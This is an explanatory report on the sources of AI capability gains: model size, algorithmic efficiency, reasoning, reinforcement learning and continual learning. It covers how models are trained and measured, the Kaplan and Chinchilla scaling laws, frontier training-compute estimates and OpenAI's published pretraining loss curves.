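# What makes AI models better: model size, algorithmic efficiency, reasoning, reinforcement learning and continual learning

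## How language models are trained and how their quality is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. A program picks one of the more likely fragments, appends it, and runs the network again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way, and so do the agents that write and run software.

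These models have improved quickly. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes GPT-2, released in 2019, as arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. By 2026, he reports, a newer OpenAI model was resolving open questions in mathematics. Over the same period, developers trained larger models with more computing power, found algorithms and data that got more out of that power, taught models to reason in writing before answering, and trained them by trial and error on tasks that a computer can grade. A fifth possible source of improvement, continual learning, would let a model keep learning from experience after its release. Anyone forecasting the next few years needs to know which of these methods produced the gains so far, because they draw on different resources and may stop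 yielding improvements at different times.

### One model from start to finish

Most leading developers keep their training methods private, so an open model makes the best example. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released its Olmo 3 models with the data, code and intermediate versions, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the adjustable numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. They are random before training. The network receives text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words.

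In pretraining, the first stage, the network predicts each next token in a text, and an algorithm adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 32B was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens from sources including crawled web text and academic papers. In the second stage, called midtraining, the team made two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, on material chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and merged the resulting models. A third stage, on 100 billion tokens that included many long documents, increased the amount of text the model can handle at once to about 65,000 tokens.

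At this point the team had a base model. A base model continues text and does little else: given a question, it may answer, or it may carry on with more questions of the same kind. Post-training turns it into something usable. For Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, this took three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example prompts with good answers, many of them with long passages of reasoning.
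2. Preference tuning, in which it trains on pairs of answers and shifts towards the better one of each pair.
3. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, researchers speak of RL with verifiable rewards.

Ettinger and colleagues saw gains at each step. The whole process took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with about 47 days for the base model and about 9 for post-training, including repeated runs to find good settings. Commercial laboratories may divide their effort quite differently.

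A finished model may write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer, or it may answer directly. Olmo 3 Think does the former. From the same base model, the team also trained Olmo 3 Instruct to answer directly, for users who care more about speed. Other developers put both modes into one model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss open model that lets users turn thinking on or off for each request. Turning it on raises the 8-billion-parameter version's results in mathematics by up to 20 points. The weights are identical in both modes, so the whole gain comes from what the model does when answering.

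The five drivers act at different places along this path:

- Model size acts in pretraining, where a larger network usually also means more computation and more text.
- Algorithmic efficiency can act at any training stage, through better methods or better data, though most measurements of it cover pretraining.
- Reasoning acts when the model answers. Fine-tuning and RL teach the model to do it well.
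- RL acts in post-training.
- Continual learning would act after release. A released model's weights normally stay as they are, and a developer who wants a better model trains a new version. The Apertus team did this when it took its 2025 models and continued their pretraining on 2 to 4 trillion further tokens.

Pachocki describes pretraining as creating latent capabilities and everything later as ways to elicit them. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka similarly credits pretraining with the model's knowledge and post-training with its access to that knowledge. This division is a good first approximation, but Pachocki concedes that algorithmic progress can blur the line between the phases, and researchers disagree about how much new capability RL adds.

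### Counting compute

Developers count training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A standard approximation gives the total for a training run:

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or four more. For the main pretraining run of Olmo 3 32B, the rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

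By the team's own timings, the run used 512 chips for 9.5 days and then 1,024 chips for 35 days, or about 3.5 billion chip-seconds. For the estimate to be right, each chip must have averaged about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is plausible for an H100. The rule leaves out part of the work of relating distant tokens to each other. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, it counts only the active parameters.

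Answering takes less compute per token than training, about two operations per parameter, because the parameters stay fixed. A 32-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP for a direct answer of 500 tokens. If it first writes a chain of thought and produces 10,000 tokens in all, it uses twenty times as much. This inference compute is tiny compared with the training run, but it recurs with every question. RL requires both training and inference compute, since the model has to write out its attempts before the algorithm can learn from them.

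Researchers nearly always plot results against the logarithm of compute, so that each step along the axis multiplies compute by ten. One reason is that experiments span a wide range of compute. On an ordinary axis ten centimetres long that ended at 10²⁴ FLOP, a run of 10²¹ FLOP would sit a tenth of a millimetre from the origin, and smaller runs would be too close to it to distinguish. The other reason is that performance tends to depend on ratios of compute. Going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP improves performance by broadly the same amount as going from 10²³ to 10²⁴, although the second step takes ten times as much additional compute. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to this pattern.

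### Pretraining loss

The oldest measure of quality is how well the base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and it does the same for every other token. The average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is the pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A token contributes 0.69 to the average if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if the probability was 5%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.8 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.2, which is equivalent to choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

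Loss is a useful measure partly because it changes smoothly, even in small models, where a test of skill might show no improvement. It also tracks abilities that people care about. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes on 12 datasets and found that loss predicted their performance regardless of model size or the amount of training data. On some tasks, models began to do better than guessing only once their loss fell below a certain threshold. A smooth fall in loss can therefore accompany a sudden gain in a particular skill, and loss alone isn't enough to predict which skill will improve next.

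Pachocki, who wants the industry to adopt this measure, acknowledges several weaknesses. Developers' figures are hard to compare because they test on different datasets and train on different mixtures of data. (They also split text into tokens differently, which affects the per-token average.) Predicting text isn't a task that anybody needs done. The lowest possible loss is unknown because nobody knows how unpredictable text is. Chain-of-thought reasoning also drastically raises capabilities without changing the loss. This last weakness matters most when attributing past progress to different causes. Loss reflects model size and the part of algorithmic efficiency that belongs to pretraining, but not reasoning. Because it describes the base model, it also excludes gains from RL or later learning.

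### Benchmark scores

A benchmark consists of a scoring rule and a fixed set of tasks, such as competition math problems or bugs to fix in real software. It tests the finished model on tasks closer to actual use, so its scores can reflect gains from any of the drivers covered in this report.

Each benchmark can distinguish between models only over a limited range of ability. As models improve, their scores follow an S-shaped curve, which is flat while almost every question is too hard, then steep, then flat again near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is far more capable. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A benchmark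 is saturated when the leading models reach the upper flat part of the curve. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, this usually takes one to three years. A single benchmark therefore covers too short a period to show a long-term trend.

Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's ability, because test questions sometimes appear in the training data and developers can train towards the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. RL has made this harder to avoid. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observes that anything a program can grade can also serve as a training environment, so test designers have to build tasks more realistic than those laboratories already train on.

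### Combined measures

One remedy for saturation is to join many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* the steepness of its S-curve. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The fit estimates all three quantities together, from every score available, and models that took several of the tests tie the easy ones to the hard ones. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, sits at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, at 150. In a worked example, two benchmarks have the same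 difficulty of 145.4. On the steeper one, ARC-AGI, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On the shallower one, WeirdML, it needs about 35.

The fit uses no information about compute or release dates, so the index can be used to study how much compute contributed without assuming the answer.

The ECI's main simplification is that it reduces a model's capability to a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images, which suggests that laboratories specialise. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, and modelling assumptions set the spacing between scores. Claims that progress on the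 ECI has sped up or slowed down therefore depend on those assumptions too.

An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert takes to complete it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

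The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not its working time. An agent usually finishes a "two-hour" task much faster than a person would. The estimates are also imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are tidier than most paid work, and the horizon for operating a computer by sight was 40 to 100 times shorter than the one for software. Still, the two combined measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its benchmark-based capability score with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

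### The compute-equivalent gain

None of these yardsticks makes it obvious how to compare a better algorithm with a bigger training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common currency, the compute-equivalent gain. The recipe is short:

1. Train a model with compute *C* in the old way and record its performance.
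2. Train a model with the same compute *C*, add the new method, and record the better performance.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that the old way would have needed to do as well.
4. The gain is *C′*/*C*.

Step 3 involves guesswork because usually nobody has trained the larger old-style model. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and from published results they could often derive only a lower bound. Toolformer, for instance, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

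The gain depends on the test as much as on the method. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, showed a gain of more than 3,900-fold at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. The gain also leaves out the extra compute a method needs when the model is used. Prompting a model to think step by step gave a gain of more than 9-fold on many benchmarks, but took about ten times the inference compute.

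Effective compute is the training compute actually spent multiplied by the efficiency gain. Suppose a new method needs 1 unit of compute to get a result that used to take 4, and a developer uses it in a run ten times larger than the last one. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 4 × 10, or 40, so the old method would have needed a run 40 times larger than the last one to get the same result. The factors add on a logarithmic scale, which makes it possible to attribute about 38% of the advance to the new method (log 4 ÷ log 40) and about 62% to the larger run.

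All of this assumes that a new method is worth the same factor of compute at every scale, so a method worth a factor of 4 in a small experiment is also worth a factor of 4 in the largest run. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter illustrates this with a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, in which the new method shifts the whole curve left by the same distance. The post calls this picture oversimplified, because a method can also change the curve's slope. If the advantage in the toy example grew from 4 to 8 at the larger scale, effective compute would have risen by a factor of 80 instead of 40. The shares of the gain credited to the method and to the larger run would also no longer be clearly defined, because part of the gain would have come from using the two together.

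## How performance grows with model size, data and training compute

Before a pretraining run, a developer chooses how many parameters and training tokens to use. These two numbers determine the training compute, which is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Scaling laws relate them to the finished base model's loss. A developer can fit such a law to many small, cheap runs and use it to plan an expensive one.

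### Kaplan's power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the laws that guided the first very large models. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained networks of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell smoothly with each of three quantities, as long as the other two weren't holding it back:

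$$L \propto N^{-0.076}, \qquad L \propto D^{-0.095}, \qquad L \propto C^{-0.050}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *C* the training compute. These are power laws, so increasing *N*, *D* or *C* by a given factor always lowers the loss by a fixed percentage. Doubling the parameters lowers it by 5%, and ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowers it by 11%. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

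Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and data, and strongly favoured size. By their exponents, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict the laws above, where data has the larger exponent. The two are compatible because larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss after seeing less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer should train a very large model and stop well before its loss levels off.

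Developers did roughly that. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens.

### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later, a DeepMind team found that these models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods, they fixed compute at nine levels and varied the model size at each, so larger models were trained on fewer tokens. At each level, an intermediate size had the lowest loss, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest had too little training text. As compute grew, the best model size and the best number of tokens grew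 at almost the same rate. The other two methods gave similar results, so with ten times the compute, a model should have about 3.2 times as many parameters and be trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of their disagreement with Kaplan to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and the final stretch at a low rate reduces the loss further. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all its runs and took its results for shorter training from partway through, before that final stretch. This made short training look worse than it was. Small compute budgets, which allow only short training, therefore seemed to need more data than they did, and this hid how quickly the need for data grows with the budget. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

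The third method was to fit a formula to all the final losses:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

- *E* is the loss that would remain with an ideal model and unlimited data. Text is never fully predictable, so *E* is above zero.
- *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens.
- *A* and *B* set the size of these two penalties, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink.

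Kaplan's simple power laws had no floor like *E*, although his team expected the loss to level off at some point.

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model with Gopher's compute budget but a quarter of its parameters and over four times its data. This model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It beat Gopher on nearly every test, and laboratories have since treated 20 tokens per parameter as the standard reference point. (A later section counts the step from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's as a gain in efficiency.)

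The advice was sound, but the published constants in the formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the other two methods and Chinchilla itself. They also came with confidence intervals so narrow that the team would have needed around 600,000 training runs to justify them. There were two causes. The paper had rounded an exponent too coarsely, and the program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, as one of the original lead authors confirmed. The corrected constants are:

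| Part of the formula | Constant | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | *E* = 1.8172 | none |
| Penalty for limited parameters | *A* = 482.01 | *a* = 0.3478 |
| Penalty for limited data | *B* = 2085.43 | *b* = 0.3658 |

Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted estimates give about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the rest of the original paper. They also raise the estimated floor on the loss from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, so scaling can remove less of the loss than the original fit implied.

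### What ten times the compute buys

Take Chinchilla's own size, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Then multiply the compute by ten and split the increase evenly, so that parameters and tokens each grow by √10, or about 3.16. The corrected formula gives:

| | Chinchilla's size | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.43 trillion |
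| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Floor | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Penalty for limited parameters | 0.0815 | 0.0546 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.0752 | 0.0493 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9739 | 1.9211 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.053, or 2.7%, and perplexity falls from about 7.2 to 6.8. There are good reasons to think these small drops understate the improvement.

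Most of the 1.97 is a floor that no model can go below. The part above the floor falls by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. Another tenfold increase would remove about a third of the remainder, or 0.035.

The loss is also an average over all tokens, and many of those are either trivial (the second half of a common phrase) or close to unguessable (a stranger's surname). Any model does about equally well on these. Suppose the larger model were better on only one token in a hundred, such as the result of a calculation or the name of the culprit at the end of a detective story. To lower the average by 0.053, the loss on each of those tokens would have to fall by 5.3. The larger model would have to give the right token nearly 200 times the probability that the smaller one did, for example 78% instead of 0.4%. Real improvements aren't this concentrated, but the example shows how a large gain on the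 hard parts of a text can lower the average only slightly.

The absolute numbers apply only to DeepMind's data and its way of splitting text into tokens. The formula is also less reliable outside the range of the experiments it was fitted to, and the example above lies well outside that range. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla. *Skaling* (2026) tests the Chinchilla formula against a newer law on several collections of training runs. On one of them, the Chinchilla formula's errors were about three times the newer law's when extrapolating to larger models and about twice the newer law's when extrapolating to more data, even though its R² was 0.995. On runs far outside the fitted range, the two laws did about equally well, and both did much worse than inside it.

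### Why developers depart from the formula

The Chinchilla ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. A developer with millions of users also has to pay for running the model, and running costs rise with the number of parameters. Such a developer may therefore be better off training a smaller model with a much higher ratio of text to parameters, which is called over-training.

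The corrected formula predicts that a model of 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, would match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, which takes 30% more training compute. Once trained, the smaller model needs half as much compute to process each token. This saves about 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so the savings make up for the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. At 10,000 tokens per answer, a plausible length with a chain of thought, that is around 250 million answers, which a popular chatbot would reach quickly. Shrinking the model further soon requires much more training compute. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need about 21 times as many tokens and five times as much training compute as Chinchilla to match its loss.

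The ratio of tokens to parameters has risen substantially since GPT-3. In the table below, the figures for the first three models come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and those for Olmo 3 come from its developers. The token counts for Llama 3.1 and Qwen-2.5, open models from Meta and Alibaba, are calculated from Epoch AI's compute estimates using the rule of six.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
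|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | about 15.6 trillion | about 39 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | about 170 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 72 billion | about 18 trillion | about 250 |

RL gives developers another reason to keep models small, because the model has to generate many attempts during training. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), an essay from an AI safety organisation, infers from response speeds that xAI's Grok 3 was much smaller than the best size for its compute. It suggests xAI probably did this to make the model cheaper to use and easier to train with RL. That choice meant giving up part of the gain from a very large pretraining run.

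Mixture-of-experts models can have more parameters without a matching increase in compute per token. In an ordinary, "dense" network, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts network contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, for example, has about a trillion parameters, spread across 512 experts and other shared parts. For each token, it uses 8 experts and about 35 billion parameters. The model still needs memory for all its parameters, but its compute per token depends on the ones it uses.

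The extra parameters in a mixture-of-experts model still help because different experts can store different things, but a trillion-parameter model of this kind isn't equivalent to a dense model of the same size. Hoffmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which the advantage of adding experts shrank as models grew. They add that those experiments kept the number of training tokens fixed, which may have made the advantage look smaller than it was.

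Model size is a poor measure of scale. Qwen-2.5 72B has about a quarter of Gopher's parameters, but its developers used about 14 times as much compute to train it. A reported parameter count may refer to total or active parameters, and it leaves out the amount of training text. Researchers who track long-run trends prefer training compute because it depends on both active parameters and tokens.

### Training compute at the frontier

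Leading developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI prefers to work from parameters and tokens, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Where it has neither, Epoch AI works backwards from benchmark scores, which is much less certain. Its estimates include:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and training time |
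| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, training time and xAI statements |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative comparison with other models |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Scaled up from Grok 3 |

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year (90% confidence interval 4 to 6) since 2020, or about 10,000 in total. Most of the growth comes from spending. Training costs have risen by a factor of 3.5 a year, while computation per dollar has risen by a factor of about 1.5 a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives slightly more than 5.

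Grok 3, released 23 months after GPT-4, used 22 times as much training compute, which fits the trend almost exactly. It was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used only slightly more. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours and cost about $490 million, but warns that these figures depend on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

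Much less information is available about newer models. Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the trend had continued from Grok 3, the largest run by November 2026 would be about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 15 times larger. Hardware on that scale exists. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At the pace implied by the Grok 4 estimates, the whole centre could repeat the Grok 4 run in about a week and perform about 6.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. A company is unlikely to give an entire data centre to one run for that long, so this is a rough estimate of what was possible and only weak evidence of what anyone did.

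The trend also describes the largest training runs, which for a while didn't produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each new whole-numbered generation, yet GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

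Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training so much more productive that a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one that cost $200 million to pretrain. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 as well, but experiments on a model that large are slow and expensive, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

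This account is inferred from outside and rests on rough figures. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, the $200 million for GPT-4.5 would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the estimate in the table. The comparison also covers only final training runs. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. It expected the fall in training compute to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more than GPT-4.5. Post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large share of the budget, and developers could then keep increasing it only by enlarging the budget.

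### From loss to benchmark scores

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but users care about how well it performs tasks. Chinchilla and Gopher allow an unusually clean comparison of the two measures, because the models had the same compute budget and nearly the same architecture and data sources. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75, a difference in loss of about 0.08. Some of that difference may be due to leakage, since Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include the test articles. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla's average score was 67.6% and Gopher's was 60.0%.

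The gain varied widely between tasks, however. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 29.5% to 43.6%. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, both models scored 81.8%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the MMLU subjects and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. On BIG-bench, a collection of more varied tasks, it did worse on mathematical induction and logical arguments, among others. Some of these few exceptions could be due to chance, but several involve formal reasoning, so a lower loss may have helped less with that than with knowledge and reading.

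Few developers publish comparable losses, so the best available test across developers is indirect. Epoch AI checked its method of inferring training compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, the estimate was nearly five times the true figure. Even this accuracy depended on fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, since older models need more compute for the same score. Within one generation of similar models, more compute reliably goes with better scores, but loosely enough that a model with twice the compute of another may well score lower.

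The link is even less reliable for improvements that loss doesn't capture. Besides reasoning and RL, Redwood Research lists better selection of training data, longer context and better software around the model. Epoch AI doesn't apply its method to reasoning models, and the capability scores from Ho and colleagues show why. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, well above GPT-4's 1.60, as its greater compute would suggest. But o1-mini, a small reasoning model that Epoch AI thinks used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, scored 2.16, and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

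Grok 4 combined reasoning with the largest known training run, yet Ho and colleagues scored it at 2.51, level with OpenAI's older o3 and below GPT-5. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports a suspicion that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its rivals had. If so, the disappointing result came from xAI's algorithms and is weak evidence about the value of scale.

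GPT-4.5 isn't a fair test of scale. A May 2025 essay from Redwood Research points out that the model was substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, and that OpenAI probably hadn't trained it very effectively with RL, because doing so was inconvenient on a model that large. The essay therefore left open whether the returns to pretraining had fallen, or whether nobody had yet combined a much larger base model with equally good post-training.

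## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's published loss curves show

Until late 2026, outsiders had no direct way to tell whether the base models behind ChatGPT and Claude were still improving, because leading developers kept their pretraining losses secret. People argued about the returns to pretraining using estimates of compute and the scores of finished models such as GPT-4.5. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its losses since GPT-3.5. Microsoft added its own figure on the same test, and on 4 December Anthropic released a curve going back to the first Claude.

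### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measures its base models on a sample of its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. Pachocki chose these numbers because OpenAI relies on them most to judge its pretraining. He warns that they would be a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained those models on.

His text gives rounded values for only a few models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives more precise values for four others. Microsoft supplied the value for its model MAI-2 Base.

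| Base model of | Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| The OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

The last column assumes that the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning. GPT-3.5's perplexity is then e^0.99, or 2.69. (With base-2 logarithms it would be 1.99.) This means GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% (the geometric mean over all tokens), and the model with a loss of 0.76 gave it about 47%. All these losses are far below the 1.97 that the corrected formula predicted for Chinchilla, mostly because code is easier to predict than general text, since much of code is indentation, closing brackets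 and names that appeared a few lines earlier.

Pachocki ties abilities to points on this scale. GPT-3.5, at 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could use a chain of thought well, which led OpenAI to train for that skill and produce its reasoning models. What he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and he expects more between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

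Pachocki matched these abilities to the loss values after the fact. Nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the graph came out and as Pachocki himself says. Researchers therefore can't yet use the scale to predict which abilities will appear, only that a lower loss should bring something new.

The mathematics result is his best evidence that loss matters. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking solutions began to arrive once it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts this account but doubts that it shows the lower loss caused the solutions, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. A new base model usually gets new post-training too, so to isolate the effect of the lower loss, OpenAI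 would have to give an older base model the same post-training and the same problems.

### The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

GPT-4's loss was about 0.91 in March 2023, and o3's was 0.902 two years later. Mowshowitz sees little difference on OpenAI's graph even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

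The figures support much of this. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to within rounding, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same or very similar base models. Better text prediction therefore doesn't explain why o1 is so much better at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that capabilities improved faster during these years, alongside reasoning and heavier use of RL.

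Pretraining still worked despite the flat stretch, since GPT-4.5, a larger run, lowered the loss to 0.876 in February 2025. OpenAI then went back to cheaper models for its main products, and its base models did not return to GPT-4.5's level until GPT-5.5 in 2026.

OpenAI couldn't easily have kept scaling up as it had with GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. He thought such a run would in practice have occupied about half the company's chips for three months. OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for answering its users, which by one estimate took 44% of its compute. The flat stretch therefore covers a period when OpenAI wasn't making the much larger runs that would have tested the returns to scale.

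Loss can also stay flat while efficiency improves. Suppose a developer finds a method that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss. It can use the same compute to train a better model, which lowers the loss, or use half the compute to train an equally good model, which leaves the loss unchanged. OpenAI seems to have done a good deal of the latter. GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI was serving a fast-growing number of users.

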